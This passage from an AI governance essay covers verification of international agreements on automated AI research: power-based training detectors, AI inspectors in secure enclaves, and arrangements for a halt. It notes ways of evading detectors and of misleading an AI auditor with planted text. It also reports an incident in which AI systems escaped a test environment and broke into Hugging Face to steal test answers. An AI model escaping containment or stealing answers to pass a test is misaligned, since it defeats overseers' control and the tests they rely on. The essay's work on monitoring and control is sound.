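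Records made by the chips themselves could be more precise. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes meters inside a chip that count its clock cycles or other signs of activity. The chip would sign each record with a secret key, so an inspector could confirm that the record came from that chip and that nobody had altered it. More advanced versions could confirm particular facts about a workload without revealing the developer's code or data.

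The inspector would have to trust whoever designed and made the chip, which is a lot to ask of a Chinese inspector checking records from an American chip, or the other way round. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems with this approach, and say that states might have to replace existing chips that aren't secure enough.

They also describe a method that relies less on the developer's chips. The developer declares all its work, and inspectors rerun a sample on a small cluster that both sides have physically secured. If the results match, inspectors compare the total declared work with the amount of computing implied by power readings. A large discrepancy would suggest that the developer had left out some work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would record a data centre's traffic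 with the outside world for later checks like these, but the design is still only schematic.

States could make up for some of the missing technology by allowing more access. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that aren't ready. If the developer lets them in, inspectors can count a building's chips and read its meters without relying on data from the chips themselves.

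### Whether they train or run models

In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again. The site's power use rises and falls with each cycle, about once a second. Running a finished model for many customers at once produces a much less regular pattern.

Kimpson and colleagues built a detector that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. On simulated power data with two readings a second, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. When the simulated operator tried to hide the training, the detector still caught the most effective strategy within a day in 87% of runs. In a small experiment, that strategy needed 93% more compute to train a model equally well.

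These results are promising for such a simple instrument, but they come from a mathematical model of a data centre, and the researchers themselves devised the part that represents ordinary AI services. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each five-minute window, so a compliant site would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues avoid this by combining evidence from successive windows. With this method, about 0.15% of simulated day-long runs produced a false alarm.

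Sensors close to the chip can detect more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 and distinguished between training AI models, running them and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that a chip's software already provides. These are easier to collect, but they come from equipment that the operator controls.

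A detector can also learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the current drawn by one chip while it was idle or running a model, and used those recordings as the reference. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, usually within about three seconds. These results depend on a complete and honest reference recording. If the recording is faulty, the monitor can miss training with no sign of failure.

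Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. That is impressive for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. A single alarm is far too little evidence to estimate the true rate, though, and inspectors could combine readings from many chips. The test also used a model with 168 million weights, which is tiny by current standards.

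Some honest safety work may look like training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that running a model through a large set of test questions in regular batches can produce a rhythm similar to training's. A developer might check a finished model for deception this way, and such checks are among the work that most deserves an exemption.

The distinction may also become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that developers can increasingly make a model more capable by giving it more computing time to answer. A rule aimed at training would miss those gains even if every detector worked perfectly.

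### Why research agents are hard to see

When an agent plans an experiment, writes the code and interprets the result, it runs on a model that has already been trained. The power readings look much like those from a chatbot answering customers. The agent's experiments may involve training, but they can be very small. The 1,601 half-hour attempts in Anthropic's August experiment would have kept one chip busy for about 33 days. For a company with 100,000 chips, that is roughly 1/90,000 of the chip time available in a month.

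Capability research can also use little computing power. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed fewer than eight H100s, and that the computing power needed for the more demanding innovations has doubled each year.

Inspectors could therefore look for research results when a developer uses them. Scher suggests checking the code of every large training run on monitored chips for new methods. A developer could still make discoveries on a few chips, but it would risk exposure when it used those discoveries to build a frontier model. These checks suit an exemption that lets agents study existing models freely but controls the release of their findings. They are less useful for enforcing a red line on recursion because they can't reveal that an autonomous research programme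 has begun.

The alternative is to monitor what the agents are doing. Companies already run classifiers over their models' inputs and outputs to catch prohibited uses, and Scher thinks they could add AI research to the list fairly easily. Proving to a foreign inspector that the classifiers cover every relevant chip would be much harder. The classifiers would also have to distinguish an agent improving a model's honesty from one improving its mathematics, even though the two may write nearly identical code.

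### Whether people direct the research

Sensors cannot detect who decided to run an experiment, so a rival would have to rely on records, staff or espionage. The available figures are hard to interpret because they measure different things, and a suspicious rival could choose whichever alarmed it more. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026. On Anthropic's scale, an AI system leads a task if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Two months earlier, Anthropic had reportedly put people's share of directional decisions below 10%.

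*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes tracking how much AI R&D is automated and the gap between the oversight a laboratory needs and the oversight it achieves. That gap seems a better guide to human control than the share of work done by AI. But according to Bodkin and colleagues, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said at what value of its automation metrics it would limit its research.

Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless, and propose a test of understanding. Independent auditors would choose a finished experiment, a change to the training method or another piece of research. The people responsible would then have to explain it without AI help, as in a thesis defence. They would need to understand the design and process thoroughly and know the findings well, but they wouldn't have to explain why a model behaves as it does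 when nobody in the field can. If they failed, work on that contribution would stop until they had fixed the problem. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything.

This is probably the best available test of whether a human signature means anything. A team that passed would have shown that it could direct the research, but not that it had made the decisions. The proposal is also meant for auditors embedded in a laboratory, and a company would be much less willing to explain its methods to a rival government's representatives.

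Scher gives precedents for closer scrutiny. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear power plant since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview a site's staff. Interviews can reveal contradictions between employees' accounts, but people can lie, and Scher notes that scientists haven't established that polygraphs are reliable for screening.

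Whistleblowers can reveal things inspectors would never think to ask about, as Pasechnik did when he exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Scher suggests paying them and offering asylum to their families. An American programme gives financial whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

Automation may make whistleblowing less effective because fewer people will know what a laboratory is doing. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has an independent 1% chance of reporting a violation in a given year. The chance of at least one report that year would be almost 100% with 1,000 insiders, but about 40% with 50. A fully autonomous project might need very few people, so rivals would be least able to rely on whistleblowers to detect the kind of project they fear most.

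A rival could spy without anyone's permission, and a company's internal messages might show whether its researchers choose the experiments or learn about them afterwards. However, Baker and colleagues point out that other countries have difficulty checking evidence from intelligence agencies. A government may also withhold its evidence to protect the source, which would leave the accused developer little chance to correct a mistake.

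### Whether the aim is safety

Human inspectors who read a company's code to check what its agents are working on might remember its secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore propose AI inspectors that would examine code and commands inside the data centre and report only whether the project complied. They call the idea "speculative but increasingly plausible".

*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) describes a prototype in which an AI auditor reads private files and answers an outsider's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The auditor runs in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer meant to keep even the machine's owner from interfering. Both sides sign a running record of the files it reads, so neither can later deny what the auditor read.

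An answer chosen from four options carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal no more than 80 bits, far too little to copy a model or a large program. But this doesn't limit how valuable the information is. A rival could learn a great deal from one answer if the question was whether a particular training method worked.

Rowstron tested the auditor on the code for 21 published computer science papers. Whenever he supplied the wrong paper, the auditor correctly reported that the code didn't match. It was less consistent on questions of judgement, such as whether the code was complete or of production quality. Across three such questions, 18 of the 63 answers changed between the two rounds on the same code. Deciding whether a research project aims at safety seems much closer to these questions than to matching code with a paper.

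The prototype also used a simulated secure enclave, and it sent material to an outside company's model because that model was more capable than one small enough to run inside the enclave. Rowstron acknowledges that text in the files could mislead the auditor, though the signed record would preserve the evidence. Two rival states would have to agree on which model to trust as the auditor.

Even an inspector that understood the code perfectly couldn't always tell what the research was for, because agents can use almost the same system to improve a model's honesty or its mathematics. An AI inspector would do better with factual questions, such as which benchmark the agents are trying to score higher on and whether anyone has trained a stronger model on their results. States that want to use AI inspectors should define the exemption by facts of this kind.

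### What a flag is worth

Suppose that inspectors examine 1,000 workloads and 10 of them are hidden capability work. Their test catches 95% of the hidden work and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average it produces:

Correct flags = 0.95 × 10 = 9.5

False flags = 0.05 × 990 = 49.5

That makes 59 flags, of which only about 16% are right. The test is fairly accurate, but honest workloads are so much more common that they produce most of the flags.

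| Test | Flags among 1,000 workloads | Share that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 59 | 16% |
| Catches 96%, wrongly flags 1% | about 20 | 49% |
| Two independent tests, each catching 95% and wrongly flagging 5%; both must flag | about 12 | 78% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.05% | about 10 | 95% |

The second row uses the rates that Kimpson and colleagues achieved in simulations for undisguised training. Nobody has a comparable test for capability research, which is much harder to recognise. The third row also depends on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If both wrongly flag the same batch of safety evaluations, the second test adds nothing.

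A rival can learn little from the total number of flags. A completely honest state would produce about 50 under the first test, and chance would often move that count by about seven in either direction. A count of 59 is therefore only weak evidence that anybody is cheating.

A false flag wastes a few days if the response is a question or an inspection. A rival that responded to every flag with sabotage would be wrong about five times out of six, and might damage honest safety research and provoke retaliation. Even at a 16% chance of being right, a government would still have a reason to attack if it expected the hidden work to do it more than about six times as much harm as the sabotage would. A government that feared a recursion could expect that much harm.

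An agreement should therefore specify what happens after a workload is flagged and before any response. The inspected state could explain the workload, rerun it in front of inspectors or let them visit at short notice. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. But this works only if the state has agreed to inspections, and MAIM is supposed to operate before any such agreement exists.

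### Whether threats can secure inspection

MIRI raised this problem a month after the release of *Superintelligence Strategy*. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence:

1. A state can't take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. Its rivals can monitor the line.
3. They can communicate it clearly.
4. They are believably able to carry out their threat.
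5. They are believably willing to do so.
6. The threatened cost exceeds what the state would gain.
7. The state responds to costs and benefits.

MIRI thinks MAIM does badly on most of these, and that the red line is its main weakness. A model that is better at programming will probably be better at AI research too, even if nobody intended it. Post-training may improve a model further. Developers can't reliably predict how capable their next model will be, and a foreign government knows even less. Once it sees AI systems doing fully automated research, it may have little time to respond. MIRI also doubts that sabotage could do more than delay a determined developer.

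The strategy would improve monitoring by using the threat of a maiming attack to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular because a state has to be able to detect fully automated research before it can threaten to respond to it. If it needs inspections to detect the research, it can't use the threat to get them. MIRI suggests that a state might avoid this problem by threatening things with no clear link to dangerous AI, but says that this would be unprecedented and that states would have reason to resist such blackmail.

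Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence can start with what each state can do alone and later develop into international verification. Intelligence agencies would provide the early information, and rivals would have time to act on it if a recursion takes months or years, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. They also argue that states won't hurry to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

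This is a reasonable answer to the charge of circularity, because spies can provide enough information for a first threat without anyone's consent. It is a less convincing answer to MIRI's doubts about monitoring. Espionage might well reveal that a famous company had stopped directing its own research, but it would be less likely to reveal a small project in an unknown building or whether a company's researchers understood what they were approving. A deliberately ambiguous line requires less precise information but makes a mistaken attack more likely.

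An exemption offers another way out of the circle, because it would give a developer that wants to automate its alignment research a reason to volunteer for inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly expect states that want more capable AI to accept verification in order to lower the risk of sabotage. The developer could let a rival count its chips, test its staff's understanding and check which benchmarks its agents use. The rival would learn a lot about that developer but nothing about undeclared projects.

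MIRI would prefer earlier red lines, such as limits on making advanced chips or on concentrating them in data centres. Rivals can monitor these limits much better than they can monitor human control or the purpose of research. MIRI accepts that the limits would delay some of AI's other benefits. They would also hold back safety research that needs many chips, as a tight compute cap would.

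## Continuing automated alignment research during a halt

The developers automating alignment research have also begun asking for a way to slow AI development. In a full halt, nobody would train a model more capable than existing ones, and governments would have to decide whether the agents doing alignment research should stop too. Stopping them would satisfy even the strictest reading of the red line, but it would return the work to a small number of people. Letting them continue would help alignment research catch up, provided their work didn't also make stronger models easier to build.

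### What the developers have asked for

In *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic on 4 June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argued for slowing down. They report that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Favaro and Clark say this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated a fourfold gain in output, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

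Favaro and Clark want the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, so that "societal structures and alignment research" can keep up. A meaningful pause would need several well-resourced developers, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who adjudicates. Anthropic expects it would join if other frontier developers verifiably did the same. It could pause alone immediately, but thinks this would mainly change which company leads. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the company was urging an industrywide pause, but it had asked only for the option of one.

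Employees of several developers made a similar request on 28 July in a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz, posting as thezvi, reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed" so that the world can "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say that society may need more time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone.

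akrolsmir's copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shows 1,134 signatories on the first day, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Willison gives a later total of 1,324. Amodei and Pachocki signed, as did Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan. About a tenth of Anthropic's staff signed, and much smaller shares of the other companies' staff did, but Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI also helped shape the statement's wording.

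Wildeford, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party to support it when the time came (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down immediately.

In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until there are shared safety standards that developers must meet before continuing. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce these standards. In his view, the strongest reason to keep training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against other AI systems.

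### Whether the agents would keep working

One purpose of a pause is to help alignment research catch up, so Anthropic clearly expects somebody to do that research during the pause. But Favaro and Clark don't specify whether people or AI systems would do it. They do discuss AI systems that find new alignment solutions, but as one possible outcome of full recursive self-improvement, which a pause would be meant to delay.

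The employees' statement doesn't mention alignment research, but its phrase "automated AI development" could cover agents that train models to be honest. Leike, Carlsmith and Jan Hendrik Kirchner, one of the researchers behind Anthropic's August experiment, all signed, and they are unlikely to have meant to stop the work they advocate. One signatory at Google DeepMind wrote specifically about slowing the growth of AI capability. A government that built the tools for a slowdown would still have to decide whether to apply them to alignment research, and the statement's wording would permit either choice.

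Pachocki comes closest to saying that automated alignment research would continue. He favours both steering recursive self-improvement, so that alignment and monitoring improve alongside AI and people stay involved, and coordinating to slow development. He wants developers to focus "the increasingly automated research process" on new alignment methods and on safety cases for more capable systems. Automated alignment research would therefore continue through the slowdown he has in mind, but he doesn't say what the agents would do if progress towards stronger models stopped completely.

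A rival can't infer from any of these texts what a developer would still be running in its data centres during a halt. An agreement would have to specify this, and could do so in at least four ways.

| Arrangement | Research that runs | Models involved | Who sees the results | What would let development resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | Alignment research by people | Existing models, as objects of study | Each employer, unless it must publish | A long record of success in alignment |
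| Fixed models | Alignment research by people and agents | Existing models, plus weaker ones that agents may train | Each developer, unless it must share | Safety standards that a stronger model would have to meet |
| Joint facility | The same research at a site several states control | Models that the members contribute | All members | A joint decision |
| Supervised recursion | AI systems slowly design their successors | A stronger model in each generation | The supervising states | Better relations, low tolerance for risk and shared benefits |

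Hendrycks and colleagues propose the supervised recursion for some later time, as the way to resume development. The other three arrangements combine features of the developers' requests and MIRI's draft treaty.

### The cost of relying on people

A people-only rule would be simple to state, although governments would have to decide whether it banned coding assistants. If it did, Anthropic's researchers would have to go back to writing most of their own code. The loss of labour could be large. OpenAI reported on the day of Pachocki's essay that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If an agent's day were worth as much as a person's, removing the agents would cut the organisation's research effort by 3.1 ÷ 4.1, or about three quarters. But the figure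 covers all of OpenAI's research, not just alignment, and an agent's day may be worth much less than a researcher's.

Developers argue that people alone are too few and too slow to do the research, and slower research would also mean a longer halt. If agents make alignment researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated for their own work, a project that needs two years with agents needs eight without them. States would have to maintain the halt for the extra six years, while chips and algorithms in any secret project continued to improve. One commentator quoted by thezvi used to think that slowing down was pointless but, after seeing how much agents sped up the best alignment researchers, now thinks six more months might decide the outcome.

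Inspectors would also find it hard to verify that only people were doing the research, because AI agents doing research look much like ordinary chatbots from outside the laboratory. They would need intrusive access to the laboratory's records, or governments would have to stop everyone from running the most capable models.

With this problem in mind, Scher and colleagues argued that a halt should begin before any AI system could automate much of AI research. Until such a system exists, governments can concentrate on limiting training. Once it exists, people can use it to find more efficient algorithms, which would make up for limits on chips. Governments would then also have to control what people did with finished models.

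They also want a wide margin because dangerous abilities are hard to predict. Waiting would let more chips spread and give governments time to build secret facilities. They accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want an agreement that could last for decades because nobody knows how hard alignment is.

This argument was strong in November 2025, which is partly why it is harder to act on now. Agents already do much of AI research, so if a halt began today, some of the systems MIRI wanted to avoid creating would already exist. MIRI's draft leaves existing models in use and doesn't distinguish research by people from research by agents, so unless governments added a rule, its halt would be a version of the fixed-model arrangement.

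### Whether fixed models are capable enough

Under that arrangement, developers would freeze the weights of their best models and let agents built on them continue alignment research. The agents could still train other models, as agents did in Anthropic's August experiment, if those models stayed weaker than the frozen ones. A freeze would also have to cover the software around a model and the computing time it gets for each task, because changes to either can make the same weights more capable.

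Existing models are very good at work with a fixed goal. Anthropic regularly asks Claude to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Frozen agents with abilities like these could run large numbers of alignment experiments.

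Agents are less reliable at choosing a research direction. Favaro and Clark describe a test using 129 moments when an Anthropic researcher had taken an unproductive detour. Mythos Preview was given only the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which was told how the session had ended, rated that proposal better than the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time. Agents seem useful for redirecting a researcher who has gone off course, but these results don't show that they could replace the researcher.

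A halt suits this mix of strengths fairly well. Anthropic found that code review became a bottleneck when Claude began to write so much of the code. Reviewing alignment results could become a bottleneck too, and a developer under competitive pressure might approve work that nobody had properly checked. If no stronger model were on the way, agents could run the experiments while people took months to decide which results to trust.

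The main reason for doubt is that today's models may be unable to solve some alignment problems. Pachocki suspects that developing a theory of how models generalise is one of them. He also observes that practical progress on alignment has been closely tied to progress in AI generally. For example, researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after they had built models that reasoned in writing. If the next useful method depends on a kind of model that the halt forbids, agents running on existing models could work for years without finding it.

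Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear only at advanced levels of capability, and agents can't observe those problems in existing models. Fixed models could therefore probably improve tests, monitoring and repairs for systems like themselves, but they are much less likely to be able to show that a far more capable model is safe.

Freezing a model doesn't make it safe to use. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to a test they were taking. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased system and restricted researchers' access to it, according to Nolan. A halt would need a rule for such prototypes. They may be the most capable research agents available, and alignment researchers would have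 good reason to study them, but running them could be dangerous.

### Whether the findings would shorten a later dash

A rival might accept that frozen models were harmless during a halt but still worry about what would happen afterwards. If agents had spent two years improving alignment methods, their owner might be able to build a much stronger model soon after the halt ended, or might break the agreement and build one before then.

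Suppose, for illustration, that alignment findings advance capability a tenth as fast as ordinary AI research would. Two years of work would then produce the equivalent of 2.4 months of ordinary progress. If agents doubled the pace of research, that would rise to 4.8 months. Wildeford and Delaney put the American lead over China at about six months. With the 4.8 months added, an American developer that kept all its results secret could come out of the halt nearly eleven months ahead, if China had made no progress of its own.

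Success in alignment could also speed up development without directly adding capability. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become an increasingly important limit on AI progress. If agents worked out how to monitor much stronger systems, a developer could train those systems with less delay. The halt would then be working as intended, but this would do little to reassure a rival that feared domination.

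A fixed-model arrangement also depends on keeping existing chips, because agents need them to do their research. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips under close monitoring, though they acknowledge that this would let a country that broke the agreement move quickly. If the chips and the factories that make them were destroyed, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but the world would also lose the use of current AI, including for alignment research.

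States could change secrecy more easily than any other part of the problem. If the developer had to share every result with its rival at the same time as with its own staff, both sides would gain the same 4.8 months, and the American lead would stay at about six months. Sharing would make the research less useful for getting ahead, but it wouldn't make stronger models any less dangerous, because the later dash would be shorter for both sides.

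### A joint facility

States could make sharing more dependable by moving the research to a site they ran together. Members would contribute models and chips, agents would work under rules all members had approved, and every member would receive the results. The site would need strong security, because a member might otherwise copy another's model weights. Each country could guard against this by keeping control of its own models and giving the others only the agents' reports, code and data.

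Hendrycks and colleagues mention proposals for a "CERN for AI", an international project named after the European physics laboratory, and compare them to the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. They note that policymakers have shown less interest in this than in a national project. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might make a globally monitored development project one of the conditions for lifting a halt. A facility restricted to alignment research on existing models would be less ambitious than either, and states could use it to test whether they can work together before trying to build anything stronger.

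It would also give the rival better evidence than a developer's own reports. The rival's scientists could choose some of the experiments, watch agents carry them out and repeat surprising results. They would see whether a method described as an alignment technique also made models better at mathematics.

The arrangement would do nothing about a secret project elsewhere, which could use the facility's findings like anyone else. It would also spread any capability gains to every member, including one that planned to leave. Each member would have some reason to withhold its best models. If the facility received only weaker models, it would give everyone false reassurance, because the strongest agents would still be working outside it.

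### The supervised recursion

Hendrycks and colleagues would later accept supervised recursion that goes beyond existing models, and automated alignment research would be an essential part of it. They cite the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance at three in a million. Hendrycks and colleagues want the tolerance for losing control of AI to stay near that level, well below the double-digit percentage risks they fear officials might accept in a race.

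It is very hard to demonstrate a risk that low by testing. If a system passes *n* independent trials without a failure, the usual 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about:

3 ÷ *n*

Showing that the rate is no more than three in a million would therefore take about a million trials without a failure. The trials would also have to resemble the situation people are worried about, and Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can repeatedly test the later stages of a recursion at full scale without risking disaster. The supervisors would need to understand why the systems were safe, which would require something like the theory that Pachocki says is missing.

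Supervision could also lose its value gradually. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, worries that people might keep approving steps they no longer understand because an AI system argues that the steps are safe. He compares them to a judge deciding on bail after an opaque program has labelled the defendant high-risk. If judges tend to defer to a simple program in a familiar setting, people will find it harder to contradict a superhuman system that vouches for an even more capable one. Supervision by several states doesn't solve this if they all depend on the same explanation.

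### The objection to full automation

Conitzer, who studies AI and game theory, also has a more basic objection, that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". If people build an AI system, put it in charge of all later alignment work and then withdraw, the outcome depends on whether that first system is aligned. People would still do the alignment work on that system themselves, so the part of the research that the rest depends on would not be automated.

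He considers one possible exception. If the automated researchers could simulate humans faithfully, people would in a sense still be contributing. Nobody can do this at present. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of people, which would be part of the system that people had to align.

He also doubts that people could do the last step well, because they don't agree on what they are preparing for. A recursion might produce a much faster version of today's AI that still worked mainly through computers. It might produce systems that ran factories and robots but reasoned in ways people could follow. Or it might produce systems that understood the world so differently that people couldn't give useful feedback even if asked. Safeguards that suit the first outcome, such as better cybersecurity, might be nearly irrelevant to the last.

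This is a good argument against the kind of complete hand-off Carlsmith describes, but it doesn't show that the developers' plan contradicts itself. Leike accepts that people must align the first automated researcher, and thinks they can. So he and Conitzer agree that there is a crucial human step but disagree about how difficult it is.

The objection is much weaker against research in which people continue to judge the results. Conitzer thinks getting some help from highly capable AI is a good idea. If people start a recursion anyway, he thinks an automated alignment process is better than nothing, but he calls relying on it a "Hail Mary" approach. His main concern is that a real recursion might be too fast or too complicated for people to stay involved. If models were fixed during a halt, speed would be much less of a problem, and people would be working with systems they had already studied.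 His argument is therefore much stronger against a supervised recursion than against continued research on existing models.

### Deciding when the halt should end

In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), state legislators behind three American AI safety laws proposed a condition for ending a slowdown. They want frontier laboratories to work together until progress on alignment and safety has "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of the race for capability. That makes sense as a goal for a slowdown, but it wouldn't work as a condition for ending a halt, because capability wouldn't be advancing and any progress on alignment would meet it. The condition for ending a halt would have to specify how much people must understand about a stronger model before anyone trains it.

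Scher and colleagues suggest a stricter set of conditions. Alignment researchers might need a record of solving problems over several years and a consensus that their methods would work on superintelligence. States might also require strong controls on misuse and the spread of dangerous models. Agents could help build the record, but years of success with frozen models would not establish that the methods worked on stronger ones.

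Even people who share the same concerns may find it difficult to agree on such conditions. In October 2026, Conitzer joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit, to list the circumstances in which a recursion would make sense. One person declined to take part because he couldn't imagine a reasonable list. The others filled a spreadsheet with conditions that ranged from fixing security flaws in computer systems to making sure an AI wouldn't take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions differed so widely because the participants were imagining different outcomes.

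A halt could also become less stable as alignment research succeeded, for the same reason that a smaller shared loss undermines restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. Conitzer models two players who each choose whether to start a recursion. Starting one brings its owner a benefit of 1, and each recursion causes expected damage of *r* to both players. Whatever the other player does, a player who starts a recursion changes its own payoff by:

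1 − *r*

If both start one, each ends up with:

1 − 2*r*

| Damage from each recursion (*r*) | Gain from starting one | Payoff to each if both start | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | −0.5 | −2 | Neither wants to start |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.5 | Each wants to start, though both would be better off if neither did |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | Both want to start, and both gain |

Conitzer uses these values to compare opinions about the danger, but alignment research during a halt could move the players from one row to another. If agents halved *r* from 1.5 to 0.75, they would make a recursion much safer but also give both players a reason to break the halt. The halt would be most fragile when alignment was partly solved, with *r* between 0.5 and 1.

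The result assumes that the damage from each recursion adds up. If one hidden flaw would make every recursion disastrous, a second recursion adds no further danger. In that version, when *r* is above 1, a player has no reason to start alone but will start if it expects the other to. Conitzer compares this to neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. If one neighbour is going to light candles anyway, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, although both would be safer if neither lit any. He thinks the truth probably lies between the two versions.

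In either version, letting each side decide for itself when alignment was good enough would be risky. The parties could instead set the conditions before the agents began work, share the results as they came in, and forbid stronger training until both agreed the conditions had been met. A state could still refuse consent in order to hold back a rival better placed to resume.
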